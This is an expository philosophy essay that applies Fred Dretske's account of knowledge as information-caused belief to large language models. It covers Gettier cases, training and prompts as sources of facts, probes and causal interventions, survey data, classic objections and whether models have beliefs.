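# Information-caused belief as an account of what AI systems know

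## What is in question when we say a language model knows something?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. If asked for the capital of France, it will almost certainly answer "Paris". People commonly then say that the model knows the capital of France, and developers test what their models "know" with thousands of similar questions. Whether "know" is the right word is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and epistemologists have long held that a correct answer does little to establish knowledge. In 1981 the American philosopher Fred Dretske published an account on which someone knows something when the information that it is so causes or sustains their belief that it is so.

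A correct answer does little to show whether a model knows something, because the model can reach it in very different ways. Suppose the model contains nothing about France in particular and gives similar probabilities to a dozen large European cities. If the program picks among them at random and Paris comes up, the answer is a lucky guess. Or suppose the model has a habit of naming a country's most famous city. The habit gives the right answer for France, Japan and Egypt and the wrong one for Australia and Turkey. It may well be right more often than not, but it doesn't depend on where the French government sits. If the capital were Lyon, the habit would still yield "Paris". Otherwise, the answer depends on the fact that Paris is the capital. Because of that fact, people wrote atlases, news reports and school exercises that treat Paris as the capital, developers trained the model on those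 texts, and the content of the texts led the model to answer "Paris".

The answers are identical on the screen. Repeating the question a few times would expose the guess, and asking about Australia would expose this particular habit. But it is generally hard to tell habit from dependence by asking questions, because a model with enough different habits could correctly answer any list of questions a tester is likely to write.

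### Why a correct answer can fall short of knowledge

In one loose sense of "know", giving the right answer is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* cites an example from the philosopher John Hawthorne: a teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may simply count those who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Most tests of language models count answers the same way. Everyday usage may be looser still. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 people in the United States whether a man named Steve "knows" various scientific claims, varying whether the claim was true, how good his grounds were and how confident he felt. Confidence mattered most. More than half of the participants said Steve knew even a false claim if he believed it strongly, while only about a quarter said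 he knew a true and well-supported claim if he was unsure of it. These figures concern a human being and do not carry over directly to machines, but they are a reason not to rely on ordinary usage when deciding whether programs that write fluent and confident prose know something.

Most epistemologists who accept the easy-going sense think there is also a stronger one, and the stronger one causes the trouble. In a case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a card player named Dylan is fond of jacks, and so comes to believe that the top card of a freshly shuffled deck of 32 is the jack of hearts. The dealer turns it over, and Dylan is right. His belief was true, but he had only a one in 32 chance of being right, and hardly anyone would say he knew.

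The natural repair is to add justification, so that a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that this is still too weak. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but it isn't knowledge, because it is true on account of the coins in his own pocket, which have nothing to do with his evidence.

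Philosophers responded by looking for a further condition that would rule out this sort of luck, which proved harder than it looks. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that one recipe defeats almost any candidate. The recipe is to start with a false belief that meets the proposed condition and change the story so that the belief turns out true by coincidence. The condition still holds, but the believer still does not know. The recipe fails only against conditions that guarantee truth by themselves, and these risk being too strict. Our evidence about the world almost never rules out every possibility of error, so if knowledge required evidence that did, we would know next to nothing. Dretske's condition guarantees truth, since information in his sense is never false. It therefore avoids Zagzebski's recipe, but it must also avoid ruling out most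 of what we ordinarily count as knowledge.

### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text that software has split into words and parts of words, and gives a probability for every piece that might come next. The program picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function. A large model has many billions of them.

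Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point, an algorithm scores the model's prediction against the piece of text that came next. The usual penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to that piece. If the next word is "Paris", the penalty (in natural logarithms) is about 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 0.11 when it gave nine tenths. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. It checks the output only against what somebody wrote, not against facts about France, so a sentence that named Lyon as the capital would change the weights by the same rule.

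Later training adjusts the same weights further. Developers supply examples of good answers, or reward outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly, so that the model answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions, as in a quiz. Truth can influence the weights a little more directly at this stage if a checker compares the model's answer with the correct one. A human rater's scores instead reflect what the rater believes is true. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The activations, which are temporary values the model computes from its input to produce an output, vary from one conversation to the next.

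That input, the prompt, is a second source of facts. If a user pastes in a memo saying that tomorrow's meeting is in room 214 and then asks where the meeting is, the answer "room 214" cannot come from the weights alone, because nobody had booked the room when training ended. Many current assistants also run a web search and add the results to the prompt, so an answer about this morning's news may depend on the weights only for the ability to use a news report.

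The distinction matters because facts in the weights and facts in the prompt reach the answer by different routes. A fact in the weights comes from years of other people's writing, and it stops being updated when training ends. If France moved its capital tomorrow, the same weights would still produce "Paris". A fact in the prompt comes from one document that anyone can inspect, which makes Gettier's problem easy to reproduce. If a prankster forges the memo and invents the room number 214, and the organisers independently move the meeting to room 214, the model's answer is true and supported by a credible-looking document, but it is right by coincidence. When the weights and the prompt agree, as when a question about France comes with an article that mentions its capital, the answer alone doesn't show which of them produced it.

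Researchers have two main ways to look beyond a model's answer. One is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the model's activations. To build one, a researcher feeds the model many statements whose truth she has already checked, records the activations at some point in the network, and fits a rule (often just a weighted sum with a threshold) that separates the true statements from the false. If the rule also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information about truth, or about something that correlated with truth in her sample. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

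Causal interventions address this by deliberately changing an internal state or an input and observing the output. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save the activations from one part of the network, and write them into a run on "The capital of France is". If the output switches from "Paris" to "Rome", those activations help to produce the answer. A fact in the prompt is even simpler to test, because the researcher can change 214 to 310 in the memo and see whether the answer follows. The equivalent experiment on a fact in the weights isn't feasible, because it would require moving the French government to Lyon, waiting for the world's writing to reflect the change, and training the model again.

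### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), at the University of Copenhagen, made the most direct attempt to apply philosophers' definitions of knowledge to language models. They took five definitions, worked out what each would require of a language model, and surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. Respondents rated a plain statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2.

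| Knowledge as | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in the true statement and in whatever follows from it, low confidence in anything that implies its denial | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | High confidence in the true statement, together with training text that plainly states it or sound reasoning that leads to it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
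| A basic state, with no analysis into parts | On the simplest reading, the ability to state the truth in question | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief from intellectual virtue | An answer drawn from sources that the model can tell are reliable, or from reliable text in the prompt | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| What makes for correct predictions | As for true belief, but only with high probability and only across the relevant situations | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

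Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals and whether they have fur. It answered yes to both. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together, the last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on the true-belief definition the model does not know that they are. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model listed the relevant features of mammals and stated that platypuses lack some of them. On that basis they concluded that it does know by the standard of justified true belief. It also meets the predictive standard, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time.

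Both of the first two verdicts are open to doubt. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a generalisation that people assert while knowing there are exceptions, and a zoologist in a hurry might give the same four answers as Llama, so if those answers disqualify the model, they also disqualify the zoologist. The model gave its explanation in response to a different prompt. Fierro and colleagues rightly add that someone must verify the steps before they count as a justification, but even a faultless explanation would leave open whether anything like those steps led to the original "yes".

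They also asked directly whether language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, and the rest were undecided or unhappy with the question. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More respondents said such models could know things in theory: 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. The scepticism does not seem to come from a view that only people can know things, since just 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied knowledge to non-human entities in general, though respondents may have been thinking of animals.

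These figures reflect the views of a modest number of people in 2024 about the models of that time. The wording may also have mattered: Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their statement of the predictive definition put some respondents off. A later and larger survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), mentions knowledge only in passing. Of its 303 respondents, who answered between November 2024 and January 2025, 29% regarded the systems of the day as intelligent, and 44% listed the acquisition of knowledge and skills among the things those systems lacked. The other 56% did not necessarily think the systems had it, since Højer and colleagues found respondents generally reluctant to say what current systems cannot do.

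A vote could not settle the matter anyway, and the five definitions overlook the connection between an answer and the truth it states, which is illustrated by the three histories of "Paris". A model could satisfy the true-belief and predictive definitions however it arrived at its answers, as long as they formed the right pattern. The tests for justified and virtuous belief come closer because they trace an answer back to a text. But a text can state a truth for unrelated reasons, as the forged memo does, and then tracing the answer to the text does not connect it to the truth.

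Dretske's definition is about that connection. Applying it to a language model means asking whether the fact itself, by way of information, explains the answer. Dretske, who died in 2013, never applied his account to such systems, so this extends it. For "Paris" to count as knowledge, the texts must carry the information that Paris is the capital, that information must survive training in some form, and it must produce the answer when the model is asked. The model must also have something we can reasonably call a belief.

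## What did Dretske mean by a belief caused by information?

Dretske built his account on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in 1948, which measures how far an event at one end of a channel, such as a telephone line, reduces uncertainty about what happened at the other end. A throw of a fair die has six equally likely results, so it generates log₂ 6 bits of information, or about 2.6, and a perfect channel delivers all of it. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske kept Shannon's picture of a source, a channel and a receiver, but he asked what information a particular message carries, whereas engineers mostly want to know how much a channel carries on average. As he remarked in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married have no meaningful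 average.

### What a signal carries

Dretske therefore needed a definition of the content of a single signal. Call the signal r, the thing it concerns s and the property in question F, and let k stand for whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Then, by Dretske's definition:

r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

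Here P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The probability must be below 1 without the signal, so nobody receives information about what they already know. In an example from Jäger's *Skepticism, Information, and Closure* (2004), you watch Jenny walk up to the front door, but your friend doesn't see her. Her distinctive knock may then give your friend, but not you, the information that she has arrived.

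Dretske required the probability to be 1, even though 0.95 would be good enough for most purposes, and he used an example to explain why. Someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. The probability that the ball is red is 0.94, but a person who knows only what was in the bag doesn't know that it is red. If 0.94 isn't enough for knowledge, Dretske saw no reason to say that the person has the information either. Suppes objected in *Probability and information* that the counters and gauges of real science do not meet this strict requirement.

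Information in this sense is never false. Programmers use the word more loosely, for anything in a database. In his later essay *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske pointed out that a computer stores, retrieves and uses "Paris is the capital of Italy" in the same way as "Paris is the capital of France". Both sentences have a meaning, but nothing can carry the information that Paris is the capital of Italy. The sentence about France can carry the information it states, but doesn't always. If a schoolboy writes it down as a guess, it is true but carries no information about where the French government sits.

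The guess lacks a lawful dependence on the fact. Suppose Dretske's thermometer reads 72°F, and his room and yours are both at that temperature. The thermometer carries information about his room, because it would have shown a different figure if his room had been warmer, but none about yours, because heating your room would not have changed the reading. Even a long run of coincidences makes no difference. If one person happened to call a number every time a stranger in another town called a friend on a different number, the ringing of the friend's phone would still carry no information about the first person's call.

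The k in the formula seems to make the account circular, since Dretske defines knowledge in terms of information, and information partly in terms of what the receiver knows. He raised this worry himself in the 1981 book. His answer in the précis is that one can apply the definition repeatedly until k drops out. Suppose a chess player knows that her opponent's knight could have reached only two squares, because the opponent's own pieces occupy the rest. If she learns that it is not on one of the two, this carries the information for her that it is on the other. Her knowledge about the other pieces came from earlier signals, and so on back to signals that carried their information without relying on prior knowledge. It follows, as Dretske noted, that the less a receiver knows, the more information its signals must carry. A language model at the start of training presumably knows nothing, so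 on this account its first texts would have to carry a great deal of information by themselves.

### How information can be a cause

In his 1981 book, Dretske defined knowledge in terms of information. Provided there was some chance beforehand that s was not F, a person K knows that s is F if and only if the information that s is F causes, or causally sustains, K's belief that s is F. The definition needs no separate clause for truth and doesn't mention justification. Dretske thought that someone who sees a half-full bottle of wine directly in front of her in good light doesn't need reasons or evidence to know that there is wine left. He also wanted to leave open the possibility that a frog or a dog can know things, without assuming that it weighs evidence.

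Information is a relation between a signal and a fact, and relations don't act physically on things, so it is odd to say that information causes anything. Dretske answered that information causes a belief when the physical properties by which the signal carries the information are the ones that produce the belief.

Suppose you and a friend have agreed on a coded knock of three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. You hear it and believe your friend is at the door. The pattern carries that information, since other visitors would knock differently. If the pattern caused your belief, you know that your friend has arrived. But if you were so eager for company that any knock would have convinced you, you don't know it, even though the knock caused your belief and your friend really is outside, because the pattern made no difference. The same knock may also frighten a fly or rattle the windows,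 but its loudness causes those effects, not the information it carries, since any equally loud series of knocks would have done the same.

One could test whether the pattern or the loudness caused the belief by changing one while keeping the other the same, and seeing whether the belief still forms. Causal interventions on language models have this form, but researchers first have to find out which property of a text or an activation corresponds to the pattern.

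In the case of the knock, one could simply name the pattern without mentioning information. The idea of information becomes useful when many physically different signals have the same effect. A driver stops because he can see that he is almost out of petrol. The light that reaches his eyes from the gauge varies with the angle, the brightness and the distance, and according to Dretske these inputs need to share only the information they carry about the tank. The sentences from which a language model might learn that Paris is the capital of France are similarly varied. They appear in several languages, in tables and in passing remarks about embassies, and they share no string of letters.

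The words "or causally sustains" cover beliefs that came first and got their support later. Suppose a woman believes, because of a dream, that her brother has landed safely. That evening he rings her from the airport. The call didn't produce her belief, but if the information it carries now keeps the belief in place, Dretske would say that she has come to know it. (She believed it before the call without knowing it, so it wasn't part of k, and the call could still carry the information for her.)

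In *A Dilemma For Causal Reliabilist Theories of Knowledge*, Lipson and Savitt (1987) described "teflon" beliefs, which hardly anything the believer learns about the matter can dislodge. Their example was based on a magazine's account of how Ronald Reagan formed his beliefs. In it, someone holds a true teflon belief for some peculiar reason and then receives the information that it is true. The information might well have convinced him if he hadn't already believed it, so in that sense it is a sufficient backup cause of his belief, but he still doesn't know. Lipson and Savitt argued that Dretske could not identify any difference that information makes to a belief in cases of knowledge but not in this one.

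The objection still leaves us needing a clearer test of when a signal sustains a belief. One obvious test is whether contrary news would change the believer's mind. The woman would change hers if her brother rang to say he had missed the flight, while the owner of the teflon belief would not. This separates the two cases, but it defines sustaining by how the believer would respond to other signals, which Dretske's wording doesn't require. We also can't just ask whether the belief would disappear without the signal, because the woman might have gone on trusting her dream if her brother had never rung. A clearer test matters for language models because their developers typically train them on many texts that state the same fact. Removing any one of those texts would probably not change the model's answer, but that doesn't show that none of them helps to sustain it.

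### The twin, the lottery and the elephants

Dretske tested the definition on cases where most people have a firm opinion. In one, you see Jimmy come through the door and believe that Jimmy is home. But Jimmy has an identical twin, Johnny, who also lives there and might have come in instead. Johnny rarely gets home this early, so your belief was very likely to be right, and it is. Still, as long as there is a real possibility that Johnny came in, what you see doesn't carry the information that it is Jimmy, and you don't know that it is.

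The lottery case has the same structure with larger numbers. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, the probability that a given ticket will lose is 0.999999. Its holder has excellent grounds for believing that it will lose, and she is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it before the draw. This is hard to explain on accounts that tie knowledge to strong evidence, because stronger evidence is hard to think of. Dretske's explanation is that a small chance of winning remains, so she lacks the information that the ticket will lose.

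The same explanation applies to Gettier's job applicants, because Smith reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job. Dretske observed that even someone with good evidence for a false claim can't have information that it is true.

Under Dretske's definition, people who seem to be in a strong position to know something can fail to know it, as in these cases, but someone who seems to be in a weak position can also know it. For example, a gullible man will believe almost anything he is told, even that there are three elephants in your garden, so his beliefs are a poor guide to the facts. One day he looks into the garden and sees three elephants. Dretske held that he knows they are there, because the information that they are there caused his belief, and that it doesn't matter what else could have caused him to believe the same thing.

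Whether a belief counts as knowledge therefore depends on what caused that belief, not on how often the believer is right. On this view, a language model that regularly invents book titles may still know that Paris is the capital of France, and a model that answers 99% of questions correctly may not know some of the things it gets right. Finding out whether a model knows something requires tracing what caused that particular answer.

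Dretske later treated this as less settled than the elephant example suggests. In *Epistemology and Information* he described eight employees who draw lots for an unpleasant job and send their employer a memo naming the person chosen. If the memo is always accurate, it carries 3 bits, which is all the information the draw generates (log₂ 8 = 3). If the messenger loses the memo and writes a name at random, it carries none, even if the name happens to be right. But suppose the employees protect Barbara by writing "Herman" whenever she is chosen. A memo naming Herman then leaves two equally likely possibilities, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Since a quarter of the memos name Herman, the average loss is 0.25 bits and the channel carries 2.75.

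Now suppose the lot falls on Nancy and the memo says "Nancy", a name the employees write only when Nancy has been chosen. In 1981 Dretske would have said that the employer, who knows nothing of the arrangement about Barbara, knows that Nancy was chosen, because this particular memo leaves no doubt. Others say the employer doesn't know, because the employer would have trusted a misleading memo just as readily. Dretske compared the case to someone who correctly reads a value of 84 from an instrument that is perfectly accurate below 100 and erratic above, without knowing about the defect. In the later essay he declined to take sides and described the question as a choice about which signals make up the channel.

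If seeing and being told count as separate channels, the gullible man can keep his knowledge on either choice. The case of a language model is less clear. The same weights and the same computation produce both its answers about capitals and its invented book titles, and its users generally can't tell where its accurate range ends. Anyone who counts both kinds of output as one channel must deny that the model knows the capital of France, for the same reason that the employer does not know about Nancy. On Dretske's 1981 view, which stays closest to the definition, the invented titles are irrelevant to the answer "Paris".

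### Channel conditions and relevant alternatives

Taken literally, the requirement of probability 1 seems to rule out knowledge. A voltmeter's spring might weaken, the resistance of its leads might change, or a prankster might have tampered with it. Each of these has some chance of happening, and if we count them all, no reading ever makes a voltage certain. The same problem applies to a newspaper that prints lottery results. The chance of a misprint may well exceed one in a million, yet we ordinarily say that a ticket holder who reads the results knows she has lost.

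Dretske replied that nobody calculates information this way. An engineer who works out what information a voltmeter carries treats the spring and the leads as fixed and asks how the pointer varies with the voltage. Dretske called these fixed circumstances channel conditions. Epistemologists call possible changes in them irrelevant alternatives, and the calculation sets their probability to 0. Relevant alternatives are the remaining possibilities, such as Johnny's coming home, and the signal has to rule out all of them. Dretske compared this to calling a refrigerator empty when it has no food in it, although it is full of air, because air isn't the kind of thing we count. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) spells out both notions without probabilities by translating the definition into modal logic, the logic of what is possible and necessary.

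A channel condition must actually hold. If the batteries in an instrument are new and working, Dretske allows us to ignore the small chance that new batteries are defective. If they are defective, the instrument carries no information, however reasonable it was to trust it. But the user doesn't have to know that the condition holds. You can see what colour a wall is without having checked that the lighting is normal. This makes Dretske's view externalist, meaning that knowledge depends partly on circumstances the knower may be unaware of. Jäger places the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Carl Ginet in a stricter, opposing tradition, which holds that a person who knows something must also know that she knows it. Dretske rejected that requirement, and on his view someone who has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable can still see that there is beer in the refrigerator.

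Dretske admitted that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and argued that ordinary talk about knowledge is too. The danger is that we could get any verdict by adjusting the conditions. For example, an encyclopedia entry carries information about France if we hold fixed that the editors check their facts, but not if we count careless editors as a real possibility. Dretske's examples limit this freedom somewhat, because they show that channel conditions have to be stable and lasting, and that a rare event, such as Johnny's early return, can still be relevant. We can also choose the conditions before seeing which verdict they give. The choice still requires judgement, including when we apply the definition to language models.

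### Has the definition left something out?

Critics soon offered counterexamples. Most describe a person who plainly lacks a piece of knowledge and argue that he meets Dretske's definition anyway. *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* argues that such cases generally fail because the definition, read correctly, doesn't count the person as knowing. It refers to a 1985 paper in which Anthony Doyle collected several of these cases and defended Dretske. A simpler puzzle about luck shows how a defence can go. A man sees a big hairy sheepdog in a field, takes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog. He is right by luck, but Dretske's definition doesn't count him as knowing, because the sight of a dog doesn't make it certain that a field contains a sheep.

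The essay takes more seriously a case that J. Christopher Maloney published in 1983. Bob lives in a world where nobody has yet discovered that water is H₂O. He reads this idea in a science fiction novel, where it is only speculation, and believes it. When a raindrop falls on his hand, he concludes that some H₂O has fallen on it. His belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because he is relying on a novelist's guess.

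The defence that worked for the sheepdog doesn't work here, because water is always H₂O, so a signal that makes it certain that water has landed on Bob's hand also makes it certain that H₂O has. Looking at the properties of the signal, as with the coded knock, doesn't help either, because the same wet sensation carries both pieces of information. The essay suggests two replies. One is that the information didn't cause Bob's belief on its own, since the guess contributed. The other is that a piece of information has value only for someone who knows how it is connected with the signal. Both lead to much the same amendment, which is that any belief that takes someone from the signal to the conclusion must itself be knowledge.

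Maloney's case is therefore a counterexample to the definition as Dretske worded it, but the amendment is modest, since it applies the same definition a second time and doesn't require Bob to be able to defend his belief. It does set a higher standard for language models. Suppose a prompt contains accurate medical notes that a patient takes aspirin, and the model answers that she takes a drug that thins the blood. The model is in Bob's position if its weights connect aspirin with thin blood only because a novelist once guessed at the connection.

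Another objection is that Dretske gave too little weight to people's ability to tell things apart. Suppose a visitor has never heard of Johnny and couldn't distinguish the twins. If Johnny emigrated long ago, the sight of Jimmy carries the information that it is Jimmy, so on Dretske's account she knows who has come in. If Johnny moved back last week, she doesn't know, although her eyesight, memory and belief are the same. It may well seem that in the first case she is merely lucky that Johnny lives elsewhere.

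But everyone's ability to tell things apart has limits. Nobody could tell a friend from a perfect replica, and if knowledge required it, we would never know whom we were talking to. We can require only that people be able to rule out the possibilities that are relevant where they are, and Dretske does require that. The objection is still right that surroundings can contribute what we would normally credit to the knower. On this account, a language model whose developers had removed every falsehood from its training texts might know a great deal without being able to tell a true text from a false one. Someone who finds that unacceptable should probably also reconsider the case of the gullible man and the elephants.

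Morris went further in *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990), concluding that the theory doesn't give an adequate account of knowledge and that there seems to be no way to tighten it without some notion of justification, which Dretske had set out to avoid. The amendment for Maloney's case counts against that general conclusion, since it tightens the definition without mentioning justification. Yet some cases do seem to require justification. Suppose the gullible man sees his elephants shortly after a doctor has mistakenly told him that his coffee contained a drug that makes people hallucinate animals. For once he ignores what he has been told. The information still causes his belief, so he knows by the definition. Many people would say that he doesn't, because he has excellent reason to distrust his eyes and can't rebut it.

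A defender can reply, without contradiction, that the man knows and is being unreasonable. Or one can add the condition that a believer must not be ignoring strong evidence against the belief. This condition is hard to reject, and it would restore only a little of the justification requirement Dretske dropped, far less than requiring everyone to have good reasons for everything they know.

Jäger recounts a problem raised by Alvin Plantinga, in which a signal triggers a neurological instrument that produces the right belief by stimulating the brain directly. Information would then have caused a true belief in the wrong way. Jäger therefore adds to the definition a requirement that the causal chain not be "deviant", but concedes that nobody has found it easy to say what that means. The directness of the stimulation can't by itself be what is wrong. This has some bearing on language models,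 because a training algorithm alters a model's weights directly, which might seem closer to brain stimulation than to reading. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve directly, and its wearer can still know by ear that someone is at the door. The implant passes on differences between sounds, so a different knock would lead to a different belief. Plantinga's instrument is most disturbing if it produces one fixed belief whatever sets it off, and in that case the example of the coded knock already explains why the result isn't knowledge.

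### The argument from closure

Jäger's own objection concerns the consistency of Dretske's views. Most philosophers accept some version of a principle called closure. In *The Case against Closure*, Dretske states it as the principle that a person who knows that P is true and knows that P implies Q needs no further evidence to know that Q is true. He rejected it because he thought it led to scepticism. A visitor to a zoo can see that the animal in front of her is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule painted to look like one. But she can't see that it isn't a painted mule, since a painted mule would look the same. A believer in closure has to say either that she knows it isn't a painted mule or that she doesn't know it is a zebra.

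According to Jäger, Dretske's definition of information commits him to the principle he rejected. Let e be the statement that the animal is a zebra, h the statement that it is a painted mule, and r the sight of it. The argument runs:

1. The sight carries the information that the animal is a zebra, so P(e | r, k) = 1.
2. If it is a zebra, it isn't a painted mule, so P(not-h | r, k) = 1.
3. Before looking, the visitor can't be certain that there is no such trick, so P(not-h | k) < 1.

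By the definition, the sight then carries the information that the animal isn't a painted mule. If she reasons from "it's a zebra" to "it's not a painted mule", this information causes her new belief by way of the old one. She then knows by looking that the animal isn't a painted mule, which Dretske said nobody could know that way. The same reasoning would let her learn from the sight of a zebra that the material world exists. Jäger concluded that Dretske had to accept scepticism or give up his theory of information, at least in its present form. He also reports that Dretske agreed the arguments were on target but remained fairly optimistic that the theory could be repaired.

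Jäger's argument may be less damaging than Dretske's concession suggests, because Jäger has to ignore painted mules in the first step and count them in the third. Suppose the animal had a one in a thousand chance of being a painted mule and was otherwise certain to be a zebra. Both would look the same, so the chance of a painted mule is still one in a thousand after the visitor has looked. The probability that the animal is a zebra is then only 0.999, so the first step is false. If we instead treat the honesty of zookeepers as a channel condition, the chance of a painted mule is 0 both before and after the visitor looks, so the third step is false. Either way, the sight doesn't carry the information that the animal isn't a painted mule, which is what Dretske wanted to say.

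This reply puts the visitor's belief that nobody has painted a mule outside the definition, which applies only where there was some chance of being wrong. Dretske therefore needs some other account of her position. The reply also makes his view depend even more on channel conditions. Applied to a language model, it implies that the model can know that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that the world's atlases are not part of an elaborate hoax.

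### From seeing an elephant to recalling a capital

From the beginning, in the 1981 book, Dretske limited the definition to perceptual knowledge, where s is something that K perceives. K's perception of s, rather than anything K believes about s, determines which thing the belief is about. The gullible man's belief is about those elephants because he is looking at them.

Dretske also restricted his definition to contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise. The cube root of 27 had to be 3, so its being 3 generates no information, and any signal carries as much information about it as there is to carry. Dretske pointed out the absurd result that someone could gain mathematical knowledge from the assurances of Bubba, the village idiot. Judging Bubba on everything he says, on any subject, would avoid this result, as with the wider choice of channel in the case of Nancy's memo,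 but in 1981 Dretske preferred to leave mathematics out. His definition therefore can't be used to assess a language model's answers to arithmetic questions or its proofs.

Text, however, was part of Dretske's account from the start. The employer learns about Nancy by reading, and Dretske listed the printed page among the places where information can be found. Lipson and Savitt argued that the restriction to perception wasn't meant to exclude inference either. They pointed to Dretske's own examples, which include knowing that a peanut is under one shell by seeing that it isn't under the others, and learning that someone has died from a newspaper story, where the reader perceives the page rather than the dead person.

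What a language model has stored from its training texts is a harder case, because nothing like perception links the model to France. If its answer is about France at all, that is because the people who wrote the texts were writing about France and the model took over their use of the word. This requires accepting that a connection through other people's language can link an answer to its subject, as looking does in the case of the elephants.

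An AI system also uses information long after receiving it, as people do. Most people who know the capital of France have forgotten the lesson in which they learned it. Dretske called memory a common way of storing and retrieving knowledge. But storage preserves knowledge only if the stored trace keeps the features that carried the information, and those features later produce the answer. Texts from last year can carry the information that Paris was the capital then. They carry the information that it is the capital today only if we treat the location of capitals as a channel condition. This is reasonable for France, but a similar assumption would be unreasonable for who manages a struggling football club, which can easily change within a year.

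Finally, Dretske could assume that the man at the window believes there are elephants in the garden. He explained belief separately, in terms of internal structures that acquire the role of carrying certain information during learning. But it is disputed whether a language model has any beliefs for information to cause.

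## Do language models have beliefs that information could cause?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model's ability to tell us that Paris is the capital of France doesn't show that it believes this. The paper rejects the argument that the model must know the fact because it can tell us, and must believe it because knowing something requires believing it. This argument confuses what a thing knows with what we can learn from it. We can learn what a word means from a dictionary, and which animals passed by from tracks in the snow. Both carry information, but neither has beliefs. If a language model is just an enormous dictionary that answers questions, then it knows nothing by Dretske's definition, however much information its weights carry, because it has no beliefs for that information to cause.

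### How a state gets a job

Dretske saw two differences between carrying information and believing. First, beliefs can be false, unlike information. Second, a signal can't carry some pieces of information without also carrying others. As in the case of Bob's raindrop, a signal that carries the information that something is water also carries information about what water is made of. But a small child can believe that there is water in a glass without believing anything about oxygen.

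Dretske explained the first difference with the example of a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, even if the map-maker made a mistake and the place is a car park. The mistaken patch carries no information about water, but it still means water because people who make and use maps give blue ink the function of carrying that information, and a particular patch can fail to perform that function.

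Dretske proposed that brain states acquire their functions through learning, since nobody assigns them by convention. Adults show a child birds and other animals and correct her mistakes until a structure in her head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. Carrying that information is then the structure's function. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has responded without that information, and she has a false belief.

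On this account, forming a belief also means discarding information. Someone who glances around a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without believing that there are 28, because she hasn't counted them. Dretske compared her experience to a photograph of an apple, which also shows its size, colour and surroundings, and a belief to the bare statement that it is an apple. He wrote that a computer that merely passed on what it received would recognise nothing, because it wouldn't respond to what different inputs have in common. A stored copy of the training texts would fail for the same reason, but a language model need not if it responds in the same way to many differently worded sentences about the same fact.

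### Water or oxygen?

Suppose a child learns the word "water" from glasses, puddles and baths. All of these contain oxygen, so every signal that taught her the word also carried information about oxygen. Dretske held that the resulting structure has the job of indicating water, not oxygen, because its job depends on which properties of the signal have the effect, as with the coded knock. His test was to show her things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust and air. If she doesn't call rust "water", then the properties that produce her response are not the ones that carry the information about oxygen.

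A state inside a language model that seems to mark statements as true may instead indicate some other property that those statements share. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers have to test such a state on well-settled facts, which have other things in common besides being true. For example, they are easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. To separate these properties from truth, researchers need statements that have one without the other, such as popular falsehoods. If a state marks both "Paris is the capital of France" and "bats are blind" as true, its function may be to indicate what people commonly say.

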